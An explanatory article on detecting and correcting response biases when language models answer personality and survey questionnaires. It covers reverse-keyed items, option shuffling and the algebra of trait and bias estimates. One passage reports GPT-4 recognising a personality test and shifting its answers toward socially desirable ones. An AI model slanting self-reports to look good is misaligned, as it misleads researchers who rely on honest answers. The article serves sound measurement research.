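# Detecting and correcting response biases in questionnaire studies of language models

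## How a language model fills in a questionnaire, and how its answers can be biased

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character) and uses these probabilities to pick one. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these programs questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, such as personality inventories, value surveys and opinion polls. Some researchers want to describe the character of systems that millions of people talk to, some are looking for risky dispositions, and others hope that models can stand in for human respondents, who are slow and expensive to survey.

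A language model's questionnaire scores are in the same units as human scores, which makes them easy to misread. A respondent can produce a score without paying much attention to the questions, for example by agreeing with everything or always picking the last option. Survey researchers call such a systematic tendency, which does not depend on the question's content, a response bias. They have studied it in people for more than seventy years, and psychometrics, the science of building and checking psychological tests, has many remedies for it. Much of the work on language models adapts these remedies to models, which read a prompt and return a token.

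### One item from prompt to score

An item is one statement or question in a questionnaire, such as "Don't talk a lot" in the personality test that *RealBehavior* (2023) gives to models. The prompt presents the item as a statement about the model, followed by a question about how accurately the statement describes it, five options from (A) "Very Inaccurate" to (E) "Very Accurate", and the word "Answer:". A symmetric scale like this, graded from disagreement to agreement, is called a Likert scale.

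Other researchers build the prompt differently. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, ask for a number from 1 to 5 and put a short invented biography before the item. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), the model must reply with an exact phrase, such as "Agree a little", instead of a letter or number.

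After "Answer:", the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives "A" a probability of 0.40, "B" 0.16, and "C", "D" and "E" 0.08 each. The remaining 0.20 is spread over tokens that don't correspond to any option, such as the first word of an explanation. The researcher can turn these probabilities into an answer in several ways.

One way to get an answer from the model is to let it write freely and then search the reply for an option. Another is constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token except the permitted answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) instead takes the model's probabilities for the option letters, without having it write an answer, and rescales them to add up to one. In this example, the rescaled probabilities for A to E are 0.50,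 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. If the program always picks the most likely token, both kinds of written answer are "A", or 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the rescaled probabilities give an average of 2.1.

The researcher then scores the answers. Agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" indicates less extraversion, the trait this item measures, so the item is reverse-keyed. "Start conversations" is forward-keyed, because agreeing with it indicates more extraversion. Before combining the two, the researcher subtracts the reverse-keyed answer from 6. The written answer of 1 becomes 5, and the probability average of 2.1 becomes 3.9, so the same probabilities have produced two rather different scores. If the model answers "Moderately Accurate" to "Start conversations", that counts as 4 with no subtraction, and the average of 4 and 5 is 4.5. Real scales have more items. The IPIP-NEO, a public-domain personality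 inventory that several of these studies use, has 300, with 60 for each of the "Big Five" dimensions of personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

### What the score should measure

Extraversion in this sense is a trait, a stable tendency that nobody can observe directly. Questionnaire items give indirect evidence of it, and psychometricians ask two questions about that evidence.

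Reliability is how consistent the answers to a scale's items are with one another. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers rise and fall together across respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues treat 0.70 as acceptable and 0.90 as excellent. Validity is whether the score reflects the trait it is supposed to reflect. They tested validity partly by checking whether extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO correlated with those on a second, shorter inventory.

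Calculating alpha requires many respondents, and it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent in a study of language models. Serapio-García and colleagues created 1,250 respondents from each model by varying the biography and the instructions around the items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, counted each of 56 models as one respondent. Alpha therefore measures how consistently one model plays different people in the first study, and how consistently models differ from one another in the second.

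### The additive response model

Meyer and colleagues write the answer of one respondent to one item as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the raw answer, before any reverse-scoring, and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait, θ (theta), is expressed on the same scale as the answers, so θ − m is how far the respondent is above or below the midpoint. The bias b is the respondent's tendency to answer toward the high end of the scale (if positive) or the low end (if negative). It is not multiplied by k because it shifts the answer in the same direction for both kinds of item. The last term, ε, is noise specific to this answer to this item.

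Without noise, a fairly extraverted respondent with θ = 4 and a lean of b = 0.5 would answer "Start conversations" with 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. The same respondent would answer "Don't talk a lot" with 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which becomes 3.5 after reverse-scoring. The true value is 4, so the bias raises the first item's score by half a point and lowers the second's by the same amount. Because the bias moves the two scores in opposite directions, a researcher can solve for θ and b separately when a scale has items of both kinds.

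The equation is deliberately simple. It treats b as constant across a scale, leaves out differences in how easy items are to endorse, and has no term for a tendency to pick extreme or middle answers. It also doesn't limit predictions to the response scale. For example, θ = 4.5 with b = 1 predicts an answer of 5.5 to a forward-keyed item, which is above the maximum.

Suppose a model answers "5" to everything. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, k is always +1, the m's cancel, and the equation reduces to x = θ + b. The model scores 5.00 for extraversion, the highest possible score. These answers fit θ = 5 with b = 0 perfectly, but they equally fit θ = 3 with b = 2, which describes an averagely sociable respondent with a large bias toward high answers. Adding more forward-keyed items can't distinguish the two. The same model would score 5.00 on forward-keyed neuroticism items like "I worry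 about things", and this profile would not look odd, since some people are both outgoing and anxious. The answers contradict each other only when the model also gives a 5 to a reverse-keyed item such as "I keep my cool".

Meyer and colleagues found that five of their 56 models gave the same number to all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO. Most of the five were small, but one had about 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Reliability statistics do not catch this. If three models fill in a forward-keyed scale, and one always answers 5, one 4 and one 2, the gaps between their scores are the same on every item, so any two items correlate perfectly and Cronbach's alpha is 1.

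### Where bias enters

The bias that b describes most directly is a lean toward one end of the scale. In people, this is usually acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Models vary more. In Meyer and colleagues' panel, some leaned toward the high numbers and others toward the low ones, so "acquiescence" describes only one of the two directions.

Option position is an answer's place in the list of options. People favour the top of a written list, so moving an option can change how they respond. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made such a change to a poll question on how important having children is to a woman's fulfilment, moving "Essential" from the top of the list to the bottom. Among more recent models, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that two Gemini models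 leaned toward whichever of "yes" and "no" came first, while every sizeable lean among the Claude models was toward the one that came last.

An option's label is the letter, number or word that identifies it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. All the models, which went up to the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3, showed a substantial "A-bias", meaning that their probability of choosing the letter "A" differed from what it would be if the letter did not matter. Moving "A" away from the top of the list did not remove the bias.

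Models can also favor or avoid particular answer words, though the evidence needs careful interpretation. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models classification questions on legal texts. Each question had a neutral form (is the clause "Valid" or "Void"?), a yes/no form ("Is this clause valid?") and a reversed form ("Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"). In English, all five models answered "no" to the yes/no form more often than they chose the matching option in the neutral form. Braun concluded that models tend to favor the word "no" regardless of its meaning.

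His counts for the reversed form fit that conclusion poorly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, picked the first option ("Valid" in this example) 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form, so a consistent respondent would have answered "no" about 2,915 times when asked if it disagreed. It said "no" 1,390 times, and the other four models were also inconsistent. Compared with their neutral answers, the models moved toward rejecting the statement, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no".

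Huang's experiment is the better example because it varied the answer word and its position separately. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no", where 1 is the strongest possible bias. The newer Sonnet 5 leaned toward "yes".

Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes the respondent look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, now an old model, a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items per prompt. Its extraversion score rose from 3.00 with one item per prompt to 3.74 with 20, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. They attribute the shift to the model's recognising a personality test. GPT-4 could name the source of the questions over 90% of the time from as few as five.

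In the additive model, a bias toward admirable answers mostly ends up in θ, as Meyer and colleagues point out. A language model with this bias accepts "Start conversations" and rejects "Don't talk a lot", as an extravert would, so reverse-keyed items can't expose the bias.

The wording of the rest of the prompt can also bias a model's answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) produced 625 versions of each prompt by combining five equivalent wordings each of the instruction, the item and the persona with five sets of option symbols. In 13 small open models, the answers to two versions of the same Big Five item differed on average by between half a step and a full step on the five-point scale. Changing the instruction or the symbols, which carry no psychological content, usually affected the answers more than rewording the item.

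These biases usually occur together. On a scale printed in the usual order, "5", the last position and "agree strongly" are the same option, so b in the equation combines a bias toward a number, a bias toward a position and a tendency to agree. Huang makes the same point about yes/no questions, where a single token combines the verdict, the word and the position.

### Detecting, correcting and validating

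Detecting a bias requires at least two versions of a question whose answers should be related in a known way. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as synthetic survey respondents, averages the raw answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items. A respondent who agrees with both kinds will have a high average, which the audit compares with the average from a human sample. It also counts how often a model picks the endpoints or the centre of the scale.

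A difference in answers between two versions of a question is not enough to show a particular bias. Tjuatja and colleagues also scrambled letters inside words, which does not change how people answer surveys, and the answers of all nine models they tested shifted significantly under some of these changes. If typos change a model's answers as much as reversing the answer options does, the effect of reversing them shows that the answers are unstable but is little evidence that their order matters.

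Correcting a bias means changing the questionnaire or the scoring so that the bias cancels out. If half the items are reverse-keyed, for example, the extraversion score of the model that always answers "5" drops from 5.00 to 3.00. This removes the bias from the score, but 3.00 is just the midpoint of the scale. It could be mistaken for evidence that the model is averagely sociable, even though a model that had not read any of the items would get the same score.

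A corrected score still needs to be validated against a standard from outside the questionnaire, such as answers from people, observed behaviour, or a trait that the researcher assigned to the model beforehand. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a partial check, in which each persona fills in the same questionnaire twice, once told to be honest and once told to make a really good impression. A format that resists faking should show a smaller gap between the two sets of scores. But a format that gave every persona the same score would show no gap, so the check works only alongside evidence that the scores still distinguish the personas.

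Researchers often don't check their corrections against human answers. Schwager and colleagues, for example, suggest averaging a persona's answers over all 625 versions of the prompt to remove the effects of wording, but they note that they have not tested whether this brings the answers closer to people's.

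## Balancing items so that agreement and disagreement cancel out

Many psychometricians prefer to deal with response bias when designing the questionnaire. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), a review of the debate, traces the idea to Rensis Likert, who suggested in 1932 that half the statements in an attitude scale should describe the opposite attitude. Someone who holds the attitude should then agree with half of the statements and disagree with the rest, so a person who agrees with everything stands out.

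Lee Cronbach supplied much of the theory. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* describes Cronbach's work on true-false exams, which began in 1942. Students who don't know an answer tend to write "true", so they get the true statements right by luck and the false ones wrong. True statements therefore hide some of the difference between strong and weak students, and a score based only on the false statements should be more reliable and more valid.

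In 1946 Cronbach defined a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that leads people to answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. If the bias depends on the form, changing the form can reduce it, and in 1950 Cronbach advised doing so where possible. He also recommended writing clearer instructions and using special scores that measure the bias and correct for it.

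*True or False* (Primi et al., 2019) used scales of social and emotional skills, each with three forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, to predict results on a language and maths test. The reverse-keyed items predicted the results almost twice as well as the forward-keyed ones, and correcting for acquiescence narrowed the gap. This pattern could arise if people who agree indiscriminately do worse on the test. Their bias would raise their forward-keyed scores, which weakens the prediction, and lower their reverse-keyed scores, which strengthens it.

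### Solving for the trait and the bias

In the additive model, an answer is x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε. Averaged over enough items, the noise ε comes close to zero. If F is a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items (k = +1) and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones (k = −1), then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ. Rearranging gives an estimate of each, which a hat marks:

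θ̂ = m + (F − R)/2

b̂ = (F + R)/2 − m

The trait is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two averages, and the bias is half their sum minus the midpoint. When Meyer and colleagues applied these formulas to their 56 models, the models differed far more in bias than in trait.

A respondent with θ = 3.5 and b = 1 on a five-point scale is slightly above average on the trait and strongly inclined toward high answers. The forward items average 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, and the reverse items average 6 − 3.5 + 1 = 3.5 before reverse-scoring. Half the difference between these averages is 0.5, and adding it to the scale midpoint of 3 recovers the trait value of 3.5. Half their sum is 4, and subtracting the midpoint recovers the bias of 1.

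Most researchers don't use the formulas directly. They reverse-score the reverse-keyed answers, which turns 3.5 into 2.5, and average all the items. The result then depends on the mix:

| Items on the scale | Average score (true value 3.5) |
|---|---|
| 10 forward-keyed | 4.5 |
| 8 forward-keyed, 2 reverse-keyed | 4.1 |
| 5 forward-keyed, 5 reverse-keyed | 3.5 |
| 10 reverse-keyed | 2.5 |

If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the average score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. A ten-item scale with two reverse-keyed items therefore keeps 60% of the bias. Meyer and colleagues used a neuroticism scale with 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, which keeps only 10%.

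The half-difference formula weights the two averages equally, so it recovers 3.5 even from the scale with eight items keyed one way and two the other. But the estimate is less precise, because R is then the average of only two answers. With equal noise on every item, the variance of the trait estimate is 56% higher than with five items keyed each way.

Balancing removes b from the scale total but not from the individual answers. The Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used personality questionnaire, has equal numbers of both kinds of item in every scale. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* (2022) notes that its scale scores control for acquiescence automatically, but the models of individual items still needed an acquiescence variable.

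### When the bias doesn't cancel

The formulas assume that a respondent can always shift an answer by b, but answers cannot go above 5. A strong bias can therefore make a respondent with a pronounced trait look average. With θ = 4.5 and b = 1, the predicted answer to forward-keyed items is 5.5, but the respondent can only answer 5. The reverse-keyed average is still 2.5, so the trait estimate is 4.25 instead of 4.5, and the bias estimate is 0.75 instead of 1. Once the forward answers reach 5, each further point of bias lowers the trait estimate by half a point, until the reverse answers also reach 5 and the estimate stays at 3.

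Cancellation also requires the bias to be equal on both kinds of item. Suppose the respondent with θ = 3.5 has a bias of 1 toward agreement on forward-keyed items and none on reverse-keyed ones. The averages are 4.5 and 2.5, so the trait estimate is 4 and the bias estimate is 0.5. The error in the trait estimate is always half the difference between the two biases, and it can't be detected from the answers because two averages can't determine three unknowns. Unequal bias is quite plausible. According to Messick, people acquiesce mainly when they are uncertain or the item is vague, so a clumsy reverse-keyed item may attract more agreement than a plain forward-keyed one.

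Misreading is harder to spot because it looks like acquiescence. A respondent with θ = 4 and no bias who overlooks the first word of "Don't talk a lot" would answer 4 to both that item and "Start conversations". The formulas would then give a trait of 3 and a bias of 1, so an outgoing, unbiased respondent would be scored as an average one who agrees too much.

Language models have trouble with negation, so Meyer and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the reverse-keyed items without negation, such as "I keep my cool". To measure the balance of trait and bias, they correlated the forward and reverse averages across models. Dropping the negated items changed that correlation by at most 0.08 on any of the Big Five traits, so misread negations can explain little of the bias in their panel.

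### Whether models lean toward agreement

Braun tested directly for acquiescence, using about 38,000 question variations from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. An earlier test by Tjuatja and colleagues used 176 questions, with phrases such as "wouldn't you say" that can make a "yes" or "no" ambiguous. Besides the neutral, yes/no and reversed forms, Braun asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" If models acquiesced as people do, they would say "yes" to the agreement question more often than they chose "Valid" in the neutral form.

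The models did the opposite in English. The number of answers equivalent to "Void" rose by 29% to 187% when the question asked for agreement, and by 31% to 203% with the plain yes/no form. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, so his conclusion that models favor the word "no" rests on the English results.

His agreement and disagreement questions form a balanced pair, so the half-sum formula applies to them. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, with a midpoint of 0.5. A consistent respondent who says "yes" to "Do you agree?" 70% of the time should say "yes" to "Do you disagree?" 30% of the time, and any excess over a total of 100% is a lean toward "yes". Braun's English counts give the following:

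| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Lean toward "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +13 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 |

On this calculation, four models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no lean. In Polish, all five models lean toward "yes", by 3 to 31 points, and the German results are mixed. Braun got a different result because he compared the number of "no" answers to the disagreement question with the number of second-option choices in the neutral form, although a "no" to that question means choosing the first option.

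This doesn't establish that the models acquiesce. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar answers to both questions, as it would if it often missed the "dis" in "disagree". Every prompt also named "Yes" before "No", so part of the lean could be a preference for the first option. Braun notes that all his texts were legal and that he tried only one wording of each form. His counts are good evidence that these models, the newest from early 2025, contradict themselves when a question changes direction, but weak evidence that they prefer either word.

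### Why desirability survives

Balancing can't remove socially desirable responding, because it moves the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, as the trait does. In Big Five questionnaires, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* notes, the desirable end is the high one for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and the low one for neuroticism. Let d be the distance by which a respondent shifts its answers toward the desirable end of a trait. The answer becomes

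x = m + k(θ + d − m) + b + ε

and because k multiplies d along with θ, the half-difference returns θ + d. A respondent with θ = 3, b = 0 and d = 1 has a forward average of 4 and a reverse average of 2, so the trait estimate is 4 and the bias estimate is zero. More items of either kind won't help. The statements themselves have to change, for example by pairing ones that are equally flattering and asking the respondent to choose.

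Salecha and colleagues reported that reverse coding was the only remedy that reduced the desirability shift in their models. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling their order and changing the randomness of the output made little difference. On the standard questionnaire, GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end by an average of 0.81 points, or 1.22 standard deviations of human scores, as the number of items in a prompt increased. When the researchers reversed every item using negations, the shift fell to 0.38 points, or 0.54 standard deviations. Salecha told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that "even this didn't work very well".

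All the items in their reversed questionnaire pointed the same way, so it was not balanced. By the equation above, reversing every item should leave a pure desirability shift unchanged, so something else must have halved it. The results don't clearly support acquiescence, an obvious candidate. If GPT-4 also became more inclined to agree in longer prompts, the shift would be largest with only forward-keyed items, smallest with only reverse-keyed ones, and in between for the standard mixture. The forward-keyed version gave a shift of 0.76 points, slightly but not significantly smaller than the standard version's.

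The negations may have made the answers less accurate. If GPT-4 misread the direction of about a quarter of the items, three quarters of the answers would move toward the desirable end and one quarter away from it, halving the average shift. Similarly, Salecha and colleagues suggest that reverse-coded items "likely occupy a different region of semantic space" and tend to form a separate factor. The size of the shift alone is not enough to choose between these explanations. A questionnaire that measured extraversion badly would also show a smaller shift in extraversion, so the improvement might be partly due to worse measurement.

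### The dispute over reverse-keyed items in people

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether reverse-keyed items are worth using. Defenders cite benefits besides controlling acquiescence. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* points out that people disagree with a statement like "I love parties" either because they are introverted or because they are average, and that only items from the other end of the scale can distinguish the two. An unexpected reversal may also make an inattentive respondent read more carefully.

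van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, argue for dropping them. They analysed a 20-item fatigue questionnaire that 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease had completed, in which ten items describe fatigue and ten describe fitness. If the reversals did no harm, items with nearly the same content should correlate most strongly, whichever way they point. Often they didn't. "I can concentrate well" correlated 0.78 with "When I am doing something, I can keep my thoughts on it", and 0.67 with its closer counterpart, "It takes a lot of effort to concentrate on things". Some pairs went the other way, but the researchers concluded that mixing directions had added inattention and confusion without preventing any bias.

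Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because acquiescence produces the same pattern. In the additive model, the covariance of two items with the same keying is the variance of the trait θ plus the variance of the agreement bias b. For two items with opposite keying, after reverse-scoring, it is the variance of θ minus the variance of b. Items in a mixed scale will therefore agree less whenever respondents differ in how readily they agree, even if everyone reads every item correctly. Meyer and colleagues also think that some of the drop in reliability that psychologists attribute to reversed items may come from bias cancelling out of the score.

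The same confusion arises when researchers ask how many traits a scale measures. *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure* (Zhang, Noor and Savalei, 2016) compared several versions of an 18-item scale of how much people enjoy thinking, and found that both the number of reversed items and the way of reversing them changed the apparent structure. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* (2026), a German study of a short scale of how far people feel in control of their lives, found that a two-trait model fitted the answers well. A model with one trait and an acquiescence term fitted almost equally well, and the researchers preferred it as the simpler explanation.

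van Sonderen and colleagues have a better argument about people who agree with everything. Consider someone who always answers 5 on a fatigue scale. If all the items describe fatigue, the score of 5 is about right for an exhausted patient and badly wrong for a fit one. On a balanced scale both score 3, so the reversal helps the fit patient at the expense of the exhausted one. This contradicts the worked example above only because the respondent is different. In the additive model the bias moves an answer that still depends on the trait, and balancing can recover the trait. Someone who always answers 5 has given no information about fatigue, and no scoring rule can recover it. The balanced scores of the five models in Meyer and colleagues' panel that never varied their answer should therefore count as missing data.

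A separate problem is that a reversed item may not be the true opposite of its partner. The 2025 review describes an experiment in which Kam and colleagues asked people about their height. Someone of average height can reasonably disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". If those answers are 2 and 2, the formulas give the correct height, 3, but also a bias of −1, although the respondent has answered honestly. If "I am not tall" replaces "I am short", a person of average height disagrees with the first statement and agrees with the second, say 2 and 4. The formulas then give no bias, but a height of 2, which is too low. Reversing an item with an antonym can therefore distort the bias estimate, and reversing it with a negation can distort the trait estimate. The review acknowledges that its linguistic account still needs testing, but the height example doesn't depend on that account.

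Advice on reverse-keyed items conflicts. Some researchers would avoid them altogether, others object only to negations, and the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (2025) accept them as a control for acquiescence but recommend using them sparingly. However, a few reverse-keyed items cancel only part of the acquiescence bias when the items are averaged in the ordinary way, as the scale with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items shows.

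Some of these problems matter less for language models. Van Sonderen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to mixing both kinds of item in one list, where a respondent may answer an item as if it were the same kind as the last. Meyer and colleagues put each item to a model in a new conversation, so earlier items could not affect its answer. Writing true opposites is just as hard when the respondent is a model.

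### Reversing the printed scale

Meyer and colleagues propose balancing items without writing opposite statements. The researcher reverses the response scale on half of the items, so that 5 means "Very Accurate" on some and "Very Inaccurate" on others. In 2026 they described this as untested. They did try reversing the scale on every item, but that did not remove the bias. In the additive model, reversing the whole scale changes the score from θ + b to θ − b, so the bias remains with the opposite sign.

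Reversing the scale on half the items doesn't require negations or antonyms. The algebra is the same as for balanced keying, except that k now represents the direction of the printed scale. On a forward-keyed item with the usual scale, the respondent with θ = 3.5 and a lean of 1 toward high numbers answers 4.5. On a forward-keyed item with the reversed scale, it answers 3.5, which the researcher converts to 2.5. The average of the two scores is 3.5, which equals θ.

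Reversing the printed scale cancels only a preference for a particular number or position. A respondent drawn to agreement leans toward "Very Accurate" wherever it appears, and answers 4.5 on the usual scale and 1.5 on the reversed one. The 1.5 converts back to 4.5, so the average is still a full point too high. If a model's bias is ordinary acquiescence, reversing the scale would leave the bias intact, and the researcher would still need statements where agreement lowers the score.

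## Shuffling the order and labels of answer options

Balanced keying needs a scale with many items, some of which can be reverse-keyed. A census question about health insurance or a single poll question about military spending has no reverse-keyed partner. Survey researchers handle such questions by showing different respondents the answer options in different orders, so that no option gains from its place in the list. Researchers studying a language model instead ask it the same question several times, rearrange the options each time and average the answers.

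Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, treat shuffling as necessary for trusting a model's answer. They argue that no prompt is neutral, because every list has to start with some option and every option needs some label, so searching for an unbiased prompt is probably futile. They recommend averaging over a balanced set of prompts, as experimenters have long done in studies of people.

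### Reversing, rotating and permuting

Reversal needs the fewest prompts, one with the options in their usual order and one with the order reversed. Full permutation uses every possible order, which takes k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 prompts for k options. Cyclic permutation repeatedly moves the first option to the end of the list until every option has been in every position. Four options take four prompts, in the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123.

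| Options | Reversal | Cyclic permutation | Full permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 120 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 362,880 |

Schemes that use fewer orderings leave some order effects unbalanced. In the four rotations above, option 2 comes directly after option 1 three times out of four, so averaging over the rotations doesn't remove any effect of one option on the next. Reversing the list keeps the first and last options at the ends, so it doesn't help if a model prefers both ends to the middle.

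When a question has many options, researchers test only a sample of the possible orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used census questions, including one on race with nine options. They ran every order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for longer ones. For OpenAI's models, where they paid for each query, they ran at most 50.

### Position and label

Most of these schemes keep the letters in alphabetical order and shuffle the options. The first option is therefore always labeled A, so if the model favors it, the researcher can't tell whether the position or the letter is responsible.

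Suppose a model has to say whether it favors or opposes a policy. It chooses "favor" with probability 0.9 when that option comes first, as A, and with probability 0.5 when it comes second, as B. A simple model of this puts the biases on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability:

log-odds of "favor" = c + p·s + l·t

Here c is the model's response to the content, p is its bias toward the first position, and l is its bias toward the letter A. The sign s is +1 when "favor" comes first and −1 when it comes second, and t is +1 when its letter is A and −1 when it is B. If the first option is always labeled A, s and t are always equal. The two prompts give log-odds of 2.20 and 0, so c = 1.10 and p + l = 1.10, but these answers can't determine p and l separately.

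Separating position bias from letter bias takes two more prompts, in which the printed list begins with B. If the model still chooses "favor" with probability 0.9 when it comes first as option B, the bias comes from the position. If the probability drops to 0.5, the bias comes from the letter. For k options, rotating the options and the letters independently takes k² prompts, or 16 for a question with four options.

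A researcher who only wants a corrected answer doesn't need to separate the two biases, because averaging over option orders while keeping the letters fixed removes both, provided they add up as in the equation. Separating them matters for predicting how the model will behave in another format, such as one without letters.

### What the average means

Averaging the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.70, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

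The 0.70 is the share of "favor" answers we should expect if many users ask the model this question and the order is random each time. This holds however the bias works. The 0.75 is an estimate of how often the model would answer "favor" if the layout had no effect, and it is right only if the layout adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Two prompts can't test this assumption, because any two probabilities fit the equation perfectly.

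Whether we average the probabilities or the log-odds matters little here, but it matters a lot when a model is nearly certain under one order. If an option's probability is 0.999 under one order and 0.5 under the other, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, while averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.97.

Neither number describes the model's answer to any actual prompt. In a poll of people, the average over two question forms also usually matches neither form's result, but it combines answers from different people, each of whom answered one form, so it estimates something about that population. With a model, both answers come from the same respondent. If an option had probability 0.99 when listed first and 0.01 when listed second, both averages would be 0.50, the same as for a model that is undecided under either order. The first model almost always picks the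 top option, while the second may have no preference between the options. Reporting the gap between the orders next to the average distinguishes the two.

### Scales with only two orders

A researcher can list five religions in any of 120 orders. The options of a five-point rating scale also have 120 possible orders, but only two run in sequence from one end to the other. The rest are jumbled, and might put "Neither Accurate nor Inaccurate" first and "Very Accurate" between two degrees of inaccuracy. If the answers then change, the jumbled order could be the cause as easily as the options' positions. Researchers therefore usually only reverse rating scales. Reversal leaves the midpoint in the middle, so it can't correct a preference for the midpoint.

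Even reversal can mean two things, because each option on a numbered scale has a number, a wording and a place in the list:

| Version | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 = Very Inaccurate | 5 = Very Accurate |
| Wording reversed | 1 = Very Accurate | 5 = Very Inaccurate |
| List turned over | 5 = Very Accurate | 1 = Very Inaccurate |
| Both changes | 5 = Very Inaccurate | 1 = Very Accurate |

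If a model favors the number 5 wherever it appears, reversing the order of the list doesn't cancel this bias, because 5 still means "Very Accurate". Like Meyer and colleagues' proposal, reversing the wording attached to the numbers cancels the bias but leaves acquiescence in place. Comparing all four combinations of list order and wording shows whether a model favors a number or a position in the list.

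Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked eleven open models to rate short descriptions of people, for example how fair a worker's wage is, on scales of five to eleven points. Each model saw every description with the usual scale and with one that kept the numbers but reversed their meaning. This is the sensible choice if a study can use only two versions, because a single reversal addresses bias toward particular numbers and toward particular positions. The second version adds little work compared with the repeated sampling that such studies already do. In this study, each model gave 400 answers to every description.

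### Census and opinion questions

Much of the case for shuffling comes from work on models now several generations old. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found the bias toward the letter "A" described earlier, wanted to know what was left in the answers once shuffling had removed it. They used normalized entropy to measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. It is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability.

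Without shuffling, larger base models (models without further training to follow instructions) had higher entropy, and each model's entropy varied little from question to question. After shuffling, the differences between models disappeared, and entropy was close to 1 for every base model on every question. For example, when asked whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months, the base models split their probability almost evenly, while most people in the census said no. Rewording the question or telling the model to answer as a member of an American household didn't change the overall pattern.

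If a model responds only to letters, averaging its answers over all orders gives every option the same share. For example, a model that chooses "A" 80% of the time whatever A stands for gives each option that 80% equally often. Once shuffling had removed this bias, these models showed almost no preference based on the content of the options.

Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but mostly came no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, though its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. When compared with particular groups of people, models appeared to agree most with whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers, so a high agreement score depended more on the group than on the model.

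In an experiment on base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the letter and position of answer options separately, using 3,000 random arrangements per question. Letter bias was more common than position bias, and it persisted in larger models while position bias declined. They suspected that models favor "A" because many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", another common first word, the small models preferred "I" to "A". Labels such as "R", "S" and "N", which are not common first words, made letter bias somewhat less common, but the models then relied much more on position.

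Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the options on 271 opinion questions from a Pew Research panel and sampled 50 answers to each version. The three base versions of Llama 2 shifted toward the top of the list, as people usually do, by 5 to 46 percentage points. Four of the six models with further training shifted significantly toward the bottom, by 9 to 11 points, and the other two showed no significant effect. The directions of these shifts are somewhat uncertain because the paper's formula for the effect is hard to reconcile with its description.

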